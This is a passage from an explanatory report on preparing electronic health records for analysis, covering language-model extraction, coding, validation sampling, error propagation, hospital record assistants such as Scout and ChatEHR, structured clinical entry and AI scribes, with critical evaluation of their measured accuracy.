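The useless program scores higher than the model on the first measure. The second measure is a better guide here, but the detailed counts are more informative than either. When the note contained the information, the model gave the right value 43% of the time. For every value it got right, it also filled in nearly four items that the clinicians had left as unknown. Newer and larger models would probably do better, but reporting only their overall accuracy could still mislead.

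The model never gave an answer outside the permitted list. A fixed list also helps with formatting. Neveditsin and colleagues found that when small models had to extract only drugs, symptoms or personal details, 94% to 100% of their JSON output was readable, and JSON was the most reliable of the three formats tested.

### Mapping to standard vocabularies

The extracted values are still in the doctors' own words, and normalisation replaces these with standard names or codes. "Atrial fibrillation" becomes the ICD code I48, and ramipril gets the same entry whether the doctor typed the substance or a brand name. Codes alone can't show that a diagnosis is only suspected or is absent, so the table needs an extra column for this information in phrases such as "suspected heart failure" and "no diabetes".

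Schwethelm and colleagues compared their extracted lists of drugs on admission with lists that emergency staff had entered for the same stays. Only 45% of the extracted drugs matched by name, but 74% matched after the researchers mapped the names to active ingredients in RxNorm, a US drug vocabulary. The remaining mismatches are not necessarily extraction errors, since two people who ask a patient about drugs at different times often get different lists.

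Diagnoses are much harder to match to ICD codes. Only 4% of the diagnoses in the discharge summaries exactly matched the title of an ICD code assigned to the same stay. Expanding abbreviations and dropping phrases such as "unspecified" raised the share to 16%, and accepting similar wording raised it to 45%. Doctors often combine in one phrase what the ICD splits into several codes, or add details it leaves out. The researchers therefore kept the doctors' wording, so anyone who wants to find all patients with a certain diagnosis in these tables has to map that wording to codes themselves.

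Language models can propose codes directly. In the Mainz test by Lenz and colleagues, the better models gave the right three-character ICD code for more than 85% of the tumours without training for the task. Some models often returned C78, the code for a metastasis in the lungs or digestive organs. The note usually did describe such a metastasis, but a cancer registry needs the code for the original tumour, so the researchers added an instruction not to use C78. The smallest models had not learned the codes and depended on the examples in their instructions. They did badly on the urology notes when those examples came from gynaecology.

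### Attaching times

Each value now needs both the time it refers to and the time somebody recorded it, because the first is often only implied. The doctor saved the woman's form on 10 March, so "two weeks ago" means about 24 February. Her atrial fibrillation began at some unknown time before she arrived. The table shows how the whole form should look after this step.

| Variable | Value | Time it refers to | Doctor's words |
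|---|---|---|---|
| Shortness of breath | Present | 10 March | SOB |
| Heart failure | Suspected | 10 March | HF? |
| Atrial fibrillation | Present | Before 10 March, start unknown | known AF |
| Diabetes | Ruled out | 10 March | no DM |
| Smoking | Not recorded | | |
| Weight | 70 kg, estimated | 10 March | approx. 70 |
| Ramipril | Stopped | About 24 February | stopped ramipril 2/52 ago |
| Cough | Present | 10 March, start unknown | cough |

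The ultrasound scan confirms heart failure on her third day, 12 March. The table then needs a second row for heart failure, because overwriting the first row would date the diagnosis two days too early.

A typical error is linking an event to the wrong date in the text. Lenz and colleagues tested several open models on 149 passages about 25 urology patients. One task was to find when each tumour was first diagnosed. For comparison, they wrote a rule that picked the date closest to the tumour's name. The rule was right 54% of the time when it had to stay on the same line, 69% when it could look one line away and 36% when it could look two lines away. The best language model, Mistral NeMo with 12 billion parameters, reached 92%, while the smallest models did worse than the rule. Wrong dates were often off by years, with a median error of 1,520 days across all models.

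Some passages were unclear even to people. A phrase such as "history of prostatectomy for prostate cancer 2008" gives the year of the operation, but the diagnosis may have come earlier. Four annotators settled such cases by counting only dates that all four linked to the diagnosis.

De-identification removed exact dates from the MIMIC-IV summaries, so MIMIC-Note-Extract retains only expressions such as "three years ago" or "at discharge". The tables still mark whether a physical examination took place on admission or at discharge, so a researcher testing diagnostic software can leave out findings that doctors made only after they knew the diagnosis.

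### Checking a sample against human readers

Finally, people read a sample of the original documents and compare them with the table. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated the size of their sample with a standard formula. For an expected accuracy *p* and a margin of error *e*, at 95% confidence, the number of cases is

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *e*²

With an expected accuracy of 80% and a margin of error of 6 percentage points, the required sample is 171 summaries. Two doctors independently checked 50 of them, which showed how often they disagreed.

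A random sample of 171 records is far too small to measure recall for a rare condition. If 5% of patients have heart failure, the sample contains only about nine of them, and each one missed lowers the measured recall by about 11 points. To include 171 patients with heart failure, readers would have to go through about 3,400 records, or the researchers would have to select likely cases and correct for the selection afterwards.

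Readers can quickly check the software's output against the original, but they may accept a plausible answer that is wrong. In Mainz, people marked the diagnoses in the notes themselves, which takes longer. People also make mistakes. After Wiest and colleagues corrected errors in their reference answers, the measured accuracy of the same output rose from 87% to 88%. They also traced four errors to character recognition, which had, for example, turned "I/IV" into "1/9".

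Checking a sample shows how reliable the table is on average, but treating an individual patient requires checking that patient's data. Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital uses AI to identify 22 kinds of social and behavioural needs from patient records. Social workers review each assessment and the suggested help before either reaches the patient (Raths, 2026, *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine*).

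### How errors carry forward

Errors in each step carry over to the next. As with the fields of a form, small error rates add up. At 98% accuracy per step, only 83% of items are still correct after nine steps if errors are independent. The Mainz test also worked in steps, and the models looked for dates only for tumours that the earlier steps had found. If about 90% of the tumours get through those steps and 92% of these receive the right date, about 83% of all tumours are both found and correctly dated.

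Extraction errors do the most damage when the condition is rare. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have heart failure, and the software detects 90% of them (its recall, or sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the other patients unflagged (its specificity). It flags 450 patients who have heart failure and 475 who don't, so fewer than half of the 925 flagged patients have the condition. A researcher who counted the flags would conclude that 9.25% of the patients have heart failure, almost twice the true share of 5%.

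| Sensitivity | Specificity | Patients flagged | With heart failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 925 | 450 (49%) |
| 100% | 95% | 975 | 500 (51%) |
| 90% | 99% | 545 | 450 (83%) |

Reducing false alarms improves the list far more than finding every patient with heart failure, which barely helps. For a rare condition, developers should therefore work on specificity first, unless a missed patient would come to harm.

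Researchers who know the sensitivity and specificity can correct the count. The true share is (apparent share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which here gives 0.0425 ÷ 0.85, or 5%. The correction doesn't identify which of the 925 flagged patients don't have the disease, so a model trained on the flags still learns from a group in which most people don't have it.

The rates also have to come from the same hospital as the notes. If a second hospital's notes are harder to read and the specificity there is 90%, the software will flag 14% of patients, even though the disease is equally common at both hospitals. Anyone comparing the two would mistake a difference in how doctors write for a difference in disease.

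### What preparation can destroy

None of these tests detects the loss of information that the schema never included. In the finished table for the admission form, the stopped ramipril and the cough are in separate rows, as they were in the database. Unless the schema has a variable for the reason a patient stopped a drug, the software can fill in every column correctly and still lose the possible connection between the two.

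Rare details are lost for a similar reason. Schwethelm and colleagues refined their categories until they covered all the common cases, and found it infeasible to cover the rare ones. A column for an unusual remark would be empty for nearly all patients, but a specialist might be looking for that remark.

Privacy measures can break the link between documents about the same patient. To protect the patients in Turin, the project removed even the internal codes, so nobody can tell which triage note and which discharge summary describe the same person. Researchers can no longer compare the diagnosis suspected on arrival with the final one, and they can study clinicians' contradictory entries only within single notes.

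Keeping the source text next to each value prevents some of this damage. The Italian data set stores the exact passage that supports each entry, so a reader can look up the wording and see a question mark that the category left out. Schwethelm and colleagues left the history of the present illness, the account of the hospital stay and the instructions for the patient as continuous text, because these sections of the discharge summaries varied too much to fit into fields.

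## Giving the record directly to a large language model

A large language model can read "HF? known AF, no DM" without anyone expanding the abbreviations first, and it can answer a question about a patient without a table of extracted variables. Researchers and hospitals have therefore begun to give models the record with little processing. For a question about one patient, this makes most of the translating, sorting and coding unnecessary. Someone still has to give the model the right entries, with their labels and dates, and check its answers.

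### Three ways to do it

The simplest way is to put the whole record and the question into the prompt, the text that a model receives. For the 78-year-old woman with the admission form, the prompt would contain the form, the ward notes, the laboratory values and the ultrasound report. The model would receive both the stopped ramipril and the cough, whose possible connection was lost in the extracted table.

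In retrieval, software first searches the record for documents or passages that look relevant, and the model reads only those. This can keep the prompt short, but the search may miss relevant text. If a doctor asks which blood pressure drugs the woman has taken, a search for the words "blood pressure" won't find "stopped ramipril 2/52 ago".

Predictions need a different method. Software writes the record out as text, and a language model turns that text into numbers, as it did with the names of flowsheet fields. A small statistical model, trained on past patients with known outcomes, then estimates a patient's risk from these numbers.

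| Preparation step | Whole record in the prompt | Retrieval | Numerical summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining values to labels, units and dates | Needed | Needed | Labels and units needed |
| Removing copied text | Saves tokens | Stops copies from crowding out other documents | Software can keep only the latest entry of each kind |
| Expanding abbreviations and codes | Mostly unnecessary | Can help the search | Codes need their names |
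| Extracting variables into a schema | Unnecessary for a single question | Unnecessary for a single question | Needed for the outcome |
| Checking a sample against human readers | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Hospitals can also skip de-identification when the model runs on their own servers or in a cloud they control and only the patient's clinicians see the answers. Access rights then matter more, because the model must not read anything that the user isn't allowed to see.

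### The whole record in one prompt

*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested this method on the records of 183 patients from the Tampere region who had come for breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. Each record had 26 fields, which held anything from a code to several pages of text. A program put each field's name before its contents and joined the fields into one document. The model received this document with one of 21 fixed questions and the permitted answers, such as "left", "right", "bilateral" or "unknown" for the side of the tumour.

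The best of 14 models, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly. A program that chose the answer that occurred most often in the text got 45.4%. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, reached 95.1%. Stored at lower precision, it needed 20.5 gigabytes of graphics memory instead of 61.8 and still reached 94.1%. But at one reduced precision, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 fell to 65.1%, so a hospital has to repeat its tests after compressing a model.

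Models did best on facts that a pathology report states outright, such as the type of tumour. The hardest question was whether a patient had received drug treatment before surgery, which requires comparing the dates of two events. Accuracy on this question ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across models.

An oncologist reviewed the 78 answers by Llama 3.1 that the automatic scoring had marked as wrong. Fifteen were right, 15 contained harmless errors, and 48 (2.9% of all answers) contained errors that could affect treatment. The answers for up to about a quarter of the 183 patients may have contained such an error. In 16 cases, the model answered one version of a question correctly but gave a clinically significant wrong answer to another version with the same meaning.

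Although the model was given the records directly, the regional authority had already extracted only the information relevant to breast cancer and sorted it into fields, such as one for pathology reports after a mastectomy, before the researchers received the data. The median record covered 14 years in 1,792 words. The oncologist had labelled every question twice, two months apart, and the researchers dropped the 12.6% of questions on which the two labels differed. Those were probably the ambiguous ones, so the model's accuracy on all questions would have been lower.

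Whole hospital records are much longer. The longest Finnish record had 26,739 tokens. Stanford's ChatEHR system places a patient's record in the prompt, and *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports that about two thirds of queries involved more than 120,000 tokens. Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* gives an upper limit of 20 million tokens. If a record is too long for the model, the software splits it and processes the pieces in parallel, so no single pass covers the whole record. Most answers arrived in under 20 seconds, but large records took up to 50, and the software spent two thirds of that time assembling the record.

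In *ReLMem*, Meng, Dai and colleagues (2026) explain that the computing a model needs to relate a prompt's tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a record twice as long needs about four times as much. They also tested compressing patients' histories. A model used earlier hospital stays in MIMIC-IV to predict which classes of drugs doctors would prescribe on the first day of a new stay. With the full history, about 35,000 tokens on average, its F1 was 62%. With the history compressed to the equivalent of about 1,000 tokens, one existing method reached 53% and another only 6%. The researchers' own method, which updates a memory of fixed size after every stay, came close to the full-history score. The model also received the new stay's diagnoses, which in MIMIC-IV date from after discharge, so a live system would do worse.

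### Searching before answering

The university hospital Saint-Luc in Brussels has built an assistant into its Epic software. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes how it chooses what the model reads. Every prompt starts with the patient's age and sex, followed by allergies, chronic conditions, drugs and vaccinations, each with the date it was recorded. The software then lists the patient's signed documents and drops those addressed to the patient or with little content. It adds at most 20 of the remaining documents, stopping at 50,000 characters. Five daily notes of the length typical for trainees in the Oregon intensive care unit would exceed that limit.

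The assistant can also add documents from other care providers in Brussels, but only the ten most recent discharge letters, consultation notes and imaging reports. The hospital assumed that discharge letters contain everything a clinician needs to know about earlier illnesses. Many of these documents are PDF files, which another program must first convert.

Scout, a system at Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina, uses a coordinating model to read the request, plan the search and send smaller programs to look through notes, laboratory results and drugs (Gao, Balu and colleagues, 2026, *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*). The model then writes an answer in which every claim links to the passage or value it came from, so a doctor can check the source with a click.

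Retrieval doesn't necessarily reduce the amount of text a model processes. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 billion tokens for about 76,000 Scout tasks, or about 1.2 million per task. Stanford's figures for whole records work out at about 0.8 million per session. The comparison is rough because the two hospitals treat different patients and their staff ask different questions.

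Users of both systems can limit the search to a time period, which saves money. At Duke, the median cost of a task was $1.51 when it covered a patient's entire history and $0.13 when it covered the last 30 days. Between May and July 2026, Duke therefore replaced the button for searching the whole history with one for a two-year window. Users can still enter earlier dates by hand, but a two-year search will miss an operation from five years ago unless a note within the window mentions it.

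A failed search can also lead to an unsourced answer. In May 2026, the Duke team found that Scout could have given one in the rare case that a search program failed after Scout had begun to collect evidence but before it wrote the answer. Scout now checks for evidence immediately before it writes.

These results don't settle whether retrieval or a long prompt is more accurate. The Finnish study didn't test retrieval, and Duke and Stanford each evaluated their own system on their own patients.

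### Language models as record encoders

In *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders*, Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues (2025) at the Charité in Berlin tested whether a general language model can replace specialised models trained on coded records. They used the records of 6,739 Stanford patients and 15 prediction tasks, including predicting a long hospital stay, an abnormal blood value and a new diagnosis of lupus.

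The researchers replaced each code with its name and printed one entry per line, with the value and unit where available. To stay within 8,192 tokens, they kept only the latest entry for each code. This worked better than keeping the first entry, and adding simple dates made the predictions worse. The paper's example list contains a body weight of 1,801 ounces (about 51 kg) and a pulse of 121, but only the names of the creatinine and sodium tests. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a language model adapted to turn text into numbers, converted the list, and the researchers trained a simple statistical model on the resulting numbers for each task.

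The comparison models were CLMBR-T-Base, which was trained on 2.57 million Stanford records, and a conventional method that counts how often each code occurs and feeds the counts into a large set of decision trees. The table gives the average AUROC.

| Method | All tasks | New diagnoses | Chest X-ray findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.769 | 0.714 | 0.722 |
| CLMBR-T-Base | 0.769 | 0.707 | 0.713 |
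| Counts and decision trees | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B and CLMBR-T-Base together | 0.788 | 0.736 | 0.731 |
| BioClinicalBERT, an older medical language model | 0.705 | 0.707 | 0.679 |

The general model did as well as the specialised one, although CLMBR-T-Base came from the same hospital system as the test patients. But neither beat the counts overall, and the margins of error of the first four rows overlap. The language model's advantage over the counts was clearest when there were very few past patients to learn from, where it did significantly better on 8 of the 15 tasks and worse on none. The language model took almost 22 hours to process all the examples, while CLMBR-T-Base took six minutes.

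A second test used the records of 387,464 people in UK Biobank, which use different codes. CLMBR-T-Base's vocabulary covered only 16% of them. The language model can use any code that has a name, and it did significantly better on 6 of 25 outcomes and tied on the rest. When the researchers gave it only the codes in CLMBR-T-Base's vocabulary, it was ahead on just two. Most of the benefit therefore came from not having to map one hospital's codes to another's, which reduces preparation work.

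The input contained no clinical notes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can make predictions from unprepared free text. The researchers still needed a defined outcome for every past patient and had to leave out everything recorded after the time of the prediction.

### Numbers in tables and in sentences

Many questions about a record involve a calculation. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) tested whether models calculate equally well when the same vital signs appear in different formats. They took 200 patients from MIMIC-IV with up to 50 sets of vital signs each and wrote out every set as labelled fields, as one fixed sentence, and in phrases taken from real notes, where a blood pressure might appear as "BP: 120/80" or "120 over 80". Differences in the answers therefore came from the format.

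The paper gives the number of questions as 1,624, although its counts by type add up to 1,424. Some questions ask for a single value at a given time. Others ask for a calculation, such as the mean arterial pressure:

Mean arterial pressure = diastolic + (systolic − diastolic) ÷ 3

For a blood pressure of 120/80, the mean arterial pressure is 93.3. The remaining questions are about when a value was highest or first crossed a threshold, or how many readings met a condition.

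Most of the 17 models found single values more than 85% of the time, but some scored below 15% on comparing and counting. Models also did worse with the note-style text, and further training on medical material lowered some models' scores by more than 30%. Many of the 17 were small, and today's leading models probably do much better. The results for small models still matter because hospitals that keep data on their own computers often use models of that size.

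The 2024 ChatEHR pilots support the same conclusion. In an ear, nose and throat clinic, the software summarised a year of notes before each visit, and two thirds of the summaries were usable. When it drafted nurses' shift summaries from flowsheets, drugs and measurements, only one in eight was usable. Both pilots were small, with 29 patients in the clinic and six nurses judging the shift summaries, and the nursing pilot needed better instructions as well as better data.

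Duke found a similar weakness in April 2026 while testing a Scout task that writes discharge summaries. Scout occasionally misread doses that doctors had described in words, and then added them up incorrectly. The results looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write about doses could spot the mistake. The team caught it before any wrong dose reached a patient's record. Scout now has instructions to copy drug information word for word and not to calculate doses.

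### Evidence of use and evidence of accuracy

Clinicians have taken up these systems quickly, but that is not evidence that the answers are right.

| System | Use | Evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Saint-Luc assistant, Brussels | 1,028 users, 14,910 conversations in five months | 190 user ratings, of which 90 were positive |
| Scout, Duke | 2,635 users, 80,465 tasks in 11 months | An earlier trial with 20 participants |
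| ChatEHR, Stanford | 1,075 trained users, 23,000 sessions in three months | An automatic check of 719 summaries |

Saint-Luc first tested the assistant in a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after trying it. After the hospital opened it to all physicians, nurses and students, 55% of users came back at least once a week. They mostly looked up specific information (37% of conversations) or asked for summaries (27%). At Duke, summaries were the most common request, making up 40% of tasks. Of the 342 Duke users with long enough follow-up, 46% were still using Scout in the sixth month.

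Griot and colleagues studied adoption and did not measure accuracy. Users rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers, and a rating is weak evidence of whether an answer was correct. In the pilot, one physician gave a positive rating but noted in the same entry that the assistant had reported an eye operation incorrectly. The most common reason users gave for a negative rating was that something was missing. One user had expected to see a tumour marker that the hospital had measured every three months for years.

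The Duke trial by Gao and colleagues provides better evidence. Seven senior physicians each designed a realistic task, such as preparing a patient's case for a cancer conference, and chose ten patients for it. Twenty clinicians and other staff did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record software, in random order. The typical time per case was 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. The senior physicians scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers had decided in advance that Scout could be at most half a point worse, and it met that limit for accuracy, completeness and relevance. According to Yeh and colleagues, the results with Scout were more complete.

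Participants had to verify Scout's answers before submitting them, so the trial measured clinicians working with the software. It doesn't show how often Scout is wrong when nobody checks. The developers ran the trial themselves and didn't repeat the accuracy test after opening Scout to thousands of users.

To measure errors without human help, Gao and colleagues had another language model split each answer into single claims and compare them with the record. People then checked every claim in the answers on five patients and found that the record supported most of the claims the model had marked as errors. Yeh and colleagues report that 187 claims were checked by hand and none was invented. If errors are independent, that result is still compatible with a true invention rate of up to about 1.6%.

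Stanford used a similar automatic method and found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 had no basis in the record and 1.60 contradicted it. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the errors were concentrated in the other half. People who reviewed the errors in an earlier sample mainly found events in the wrong order, confused laboratory values and vital signs, and actions attributed to the wrong person. Duke's experience suggests that the automatic count may be too high. But the method checks only what a summary contains, so a summary that leaves out a drug allergy would pass. Among the few Stanford users who gave feedback, 73% of ratings for summaries of a patient's history were positive.

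Estimates of the benefit need the same caution. Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR saves time worth about $2.2 million a year, assuming that each query saves ten minutes. The Duke trial measured a saving of under four minutes per case, though for different tasks.

### Missing, wrong, outdated and inaccessible entries

A model can't read information that nobody has recorded. In the Saint-Luc pilot, the assistant reported that a patient was being considered for palliative care. This wasn't in the record, so the physician marked it as an invention, but added that it was true. The doctors had discussed it but not yet documented it. An assistant that kept strictly to the record would have left it out, although every doctor on the ward knew it.

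Links to sources, like those in Scout, don't help when the source is wrong, and about half of the written diagnoses in the two dental clinics were wrong. Dates help a model recognise old information, so Saint-Luc attaches one to every drug and document. But a sentence copied from an old note into a new one takes on the new note's date.

The most common complaint in Brussels was that existing information didn't reach the model. The assistant could read imaging reports but not pathology results, which the hospital's FHIR interface hadn't indexed correctly. One physician called the system "amazing" but pointed out that it had no access to the patient's cancer history. At Stanford, once users could search records from other hospitals, they immediately expected to search scanned documents as well.

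Access to records from other hospitals can matter more than a better model. A Stanford pathologist had examined a lymph node with almost 70 special stains and could say only that it contained a cancer of uncertain type. ChatEHR then found that another hospital had diagnosed a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma. With that information, the pathologist consulted skin pathology specialists, and they identified the cancer.

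## Structured entry by clinicians as the alternative

Extraction software and language models depend on what clinicians happened to write. Hospitals could instead ask clinicians to enter facts in coded fields while they are with the patient. Mehra, Wekhof and Keller (2024), in *Additional Value From Free-Text Diagnoses in Electronic Health Records*, describe a long dispute over this approach. Doctors and nurses find structured entry cumbersome and say the data are of little use in their daily work. Administrators and the engineers who build record systems see it as the only reliable way to analyse what a hospital does.

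Structured entry lets software act on coded information at once. If a penicillin allergy is in the allergy field, the prescribing program can warn a doctor who orders penicillin. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* (Jiang-Kells, Brandreth and colleagues, 2025) cites a randomised trial in which structured problem lists, which show a patient's diagnoses and other problems, led to better and faster clinical decisions. Fixed options also make data easier to compare across wards and years, and they avoid the errors that an extraction step can add. However, clinicians can still choose the wrong option, as dentists did about half the time in the two American clinics.

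The arguments for free text are that typing is usually quicker than searching a long list, and that a sentence can record doubt, reasoning and findings that the form's designer did not foresee. The 78-year-old woman's admission form, for example, had no field for "stopped ramipril 2/52 ago, cough".

Language models have weakened the administrators' argument, because they make it easy to extract facts that doctors write down anyway. But a form can still prompt doctors to ask a question they might otherwise forget.

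### A menu and a text box in Zurich

Staff in the emergency department of the University Hospital of Zurich typed two or three sentences about each patient's symptoms or suspected diagnosis. From May 2019 they also chose one main complaint from a drop-down menu, which the hospital had added because its administrators couldn't analyse the text.

Mehra and colleagues started with 293,298 visits from 2014 to 2021, but their comparison covers only the 52,222 visits from 2019 onwards that had both a menu entry and a text. To make the text comparable, they listed keywords for each type of complaint and used software that suggested further words appearing in similar contexts. A clinician without programming skills needed only a few days for this. The researchers then sorted the menu entries and the texts into the same 12 groups, five of which appear in the table.

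| Complaint | Visits according to menu | Visits according to text | Menu entries that the text matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 12,337 | 17,302 | 79% |
| Psychiatric | 1,610 | 2,625 | 78% |
| Heart and circulation | 2,245 | 5,211 | 49% |
| General symptoms, such as fever | 7,993 | 6,852 | 10% |
| COVID-19 | 7,623 | 401 | 5% |

The menu allowed only one complaint per visit, but a third of the texts contained two or more. This limit probably explains the large gap for COVID-19. The researchers think that during the pandemic staff chose "COVID" for most patients with a fever or flu-like pain, while the text recorded the fever or pain itself. Anyone counting fevers from the menu would have missed those with a fever who were entered as "COVID".

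The extra detail hardly improved predictions. Models that estimated whether a patient would be admitted to hospital reached an AUROC of 0.82 with the text groups, 0.83 with the menu and 0.84 with both. For predicting an urgent triage score, the figures were 0.92, 0.90 and 0.92. All the models also included information such as age, how the patient arrived and which team treated them, so the text and menu may have had little to add. Mehra and colleagues argue that the text is more useful for describing groups of patients than for predicting these outcomes.

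The method may explain some of the disagreement between menu and text. The keywords matched nothing in 20% of the texts, and for 11% of visits staff had chosen a menu entry, such as "Diverse", that the researchers couldn't assign to a complaint.

### A short form for multiple sclerosis

Doctors may be more willing to fill in a form if it is short and saves them work later. On this principle, von Martial, Brix and colleagues (2019) designed a form for multiple sclerosis and related diseases, in which inflammation damages the insulation around nerve fibres. The form, described in *EMR-integrated minimal core dataset for routine health care and multiple research settings*, contains a core data set, a short list of items that hospitals and researchers agree to record in the same way.

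The researchers collected 12 discharge letters, the forms from a patient registry and two drug trials, the database fields of a biobank and part of an American data standard. Together, these contained 1,958 items and 864 distinct medical concepts. A program counted how often each concept occurred, and specialists then cut the list to 46 items. They dropped facts that the record already held in structured form, such as age and sex. They kept findings from brain scans, although few of the sources included them, because the neurologists considered them important.

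The form shows some questions only if earlier answers make them relevant. At the next visit, it fills in most of the previous answers, and the doctor updates only what has changed. When the doctor saves the form, the software uses the answers to write the diagnosis paragraph for the discharge letter, so the data doesn't have to be extracted from the text.

The university hospitals in Münster and Cologne built the form into their record systems. In Münster, 755 of 905 patients with the relevant diagnosis codes (83%) had a completed form by February 2018. A medical student had filled in some of the forms afterwards from discharge letters, so the figure doesn't show how often doctors filled in the form themselves. Neurologists rated the usability of the old way of documenting at 57 out of 100 on average, and the new way at 75. Of the 11 who rated both, two preferred the old way.

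A few of the neurologists also estimated how many minutes documentation took per visit. The outpatient averages come from four people and the inpatient averages from five.

| Visit | Before | With the form |
|---|---|---|
| Outpatient, first | 12.5 | 18.8 |
| Outpatient, later | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Inpatient, first | 18.0 | 17.4 |
| Inpatient, later | 8.0 | 5.8 |

The first outpatient visit took about six minutes longer, because doctors had to enter the long treatment histories of patients who had been ill for years. Each later visit saved 45 seconds, so a doctor would need more than eight of them to recover that time. These figures are guesses by a handful of people, but they suggest that the form suits long-term illnesses much better than one-off visits.

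Von Martial and colleagues acknowledge that the form makes doctors enter some items that don't matter for the current treatment. In return, researchers get the same items for nearly every patient. Much of that benefit was still to come in 2019 because the hospital had not yet built the automatic transfer to the registry and the biobank.

### Codes proposed while the doctor types

Software can also suggest codes based on what a doctor types, which the doctor then accepts or rejects. An audit at University College London Hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic found only 62% of inpatients' diagnoses in their problem lists. Jiang-Kells and colleagues therefore developed MiADE, a free program that works inside the hospitals' Epic record system.

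When a doctor sends a note to MiADE, the program first looks for section headings. A second component, trained on 800,000 of the hospitals' notes and 400 hand-labelled discharge summaries, finds medical terms and links them to SNOMED CT. Small neural networks then classify each condition as confirmed, suspected or absent, and as current, past or irrelevant. Where SNOMED CT has a concept that includes this status, the program uses it, so "no fever" becomes "apyrexia". It drops negated or suspected conditions that have no match in its conversion table. For example, it would keep "no DM" only if the table contained a concept for the absence of diabetes. The doctor sees the remaining suggestions next to the note, and only those the doctor accepts enter the record.

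The researchers tested MiADE on 50 discharge summaries. It detected diagnoses with a precision of 83% and a recall of 85%. When the test also covered context, precision fell to 65% and recall to 75%, so about one suggestion in three was wrong. Typical errors came from ambiguous words. For example, the program interpreted "analgesia", which the doctor meant as pain medication, as an inability to feel pain.

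Doctors didn't want to sift through irrelevant suggestions, so the live version ignores continuous prose and reads only sections with headings such as "Diagnoses" or "Problem list". Doctors who want suggestions have to write a list under a heading, which is a mild form of structured entry. A diagnosis that appears only in the narrative still doesn't reach the problem list. The researchers switched off heading recognition for the accuracy test, so its results don't show how accurate the live version is.

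In a separate test, five doctors each entered lists of ten diagnoses for invented patients. This took 132 seconds on average with Epic's normal search and 14 seconds with MiADE, a saving of 89%. The researchers call this the maximum possible saving, because the test used only correctly spelled diagnosis names listed in SNOMED CT.

In live use from late February to early May 2024, MiADE processed 1,645 documents, and doctors added 317 of its suggestions to the records of 111 patients, about one for every five documents. These counts don't show whether the problem lists became more complete. Technical problems with Epic kept the drug and allergy functions out of the first version, although allergy warnings are one of the main reasons to want structured data.

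Jiang-Kells and colleagues chose small models partly because large language models can invent SNOMED CT codes and cost more to run. They expect large models to be better at judging context, which was MiADE's main weakness. A hospital could use a large model to interpret the prose and then check every code it proposes against the official list.

### AI scribes

AI scribes, also called ambient scribes, record the conversation between doctor and patient and use a language model to draft the note. In a study of five American hospitals, clinicians who used them spent 16 minutes (10%) less per day on documentation (Mass General Brigham, *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, 2026).

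So far, scribes mostly produce text. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes a scribe at Stanford that sorts its draft into four sections (history, examination, results, and assessment and plan), but the contents of each section are still prose. In *Ambient scribe in general practice* (van Linschoten, van Loon and colleagues, 2026), Dutch general practitioners whose scribe was linked to their record system complained that it couldn't transfer measurements to the vital signs fields. A blood pressure that the doctor reads aloud therefore ends up in the text of the note.

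Studies disagree about whether scribes make notes longer. *Ambient listening in clinical practice* (Guo, Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analysed usage data from the record system at the University of California, Irvine. The table compares its findings with those from Stanford and the Netherlands.

| Setting | Comparison | Length of notes | Documentation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch general practices | 12 doctors before and after, 535 consultations | Patient's account 15% longer, assessment 19%, plan 57% | 43 seconds less per consultation |
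| Irvine | Before and after | Longer, especially in the first month | Less |
| Stanford emergency department | 10,344 visits with and without a scribe | 690 characters shorter, or about 6% | 73 seconds less per visit during the shift |

*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* (2025), a review of six studies, also found increases in note length, in some cases of 30 to 50 words or 542 characters. At Stanford, doctors chose at each visit whether to use the scribe, and used it more often for younger and less seriously ill patients. The researchers adjusted for such differences but may not have captured all of them. Shorter notes may also have left out something important, as *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (2026) points out.

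A longer note doesn't necessarily contain more facts. The Dutch notes listed about 20% fewer symptoms than before, although the section with the patient's account had grown. But they contained more examination findings and plan items. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (2026), a small outpatient trial, reviewers compared 18 pairs of notes and scored the AI versions higher for thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower for accuracy.

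Guo, Hu and colleagues interviewed 30 clinicians in Irvine for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026). Many found the drafts too long, and one called them "too wordy and paragraphy". Epic files the assessment and plan under individual diagnoses, so clinicians had to copy and paste the drafts in pieces. Several also complained that the scribe turned "possibly" into a definite diagnosis, the same error that Du and colleagues measured in AI summaries of hospital documents. An earlier study by the same group, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), found that clinicians often added the missing structure by hand, rewriting long paragraphs as lists and numbered plans or moving past operations into the proper section.

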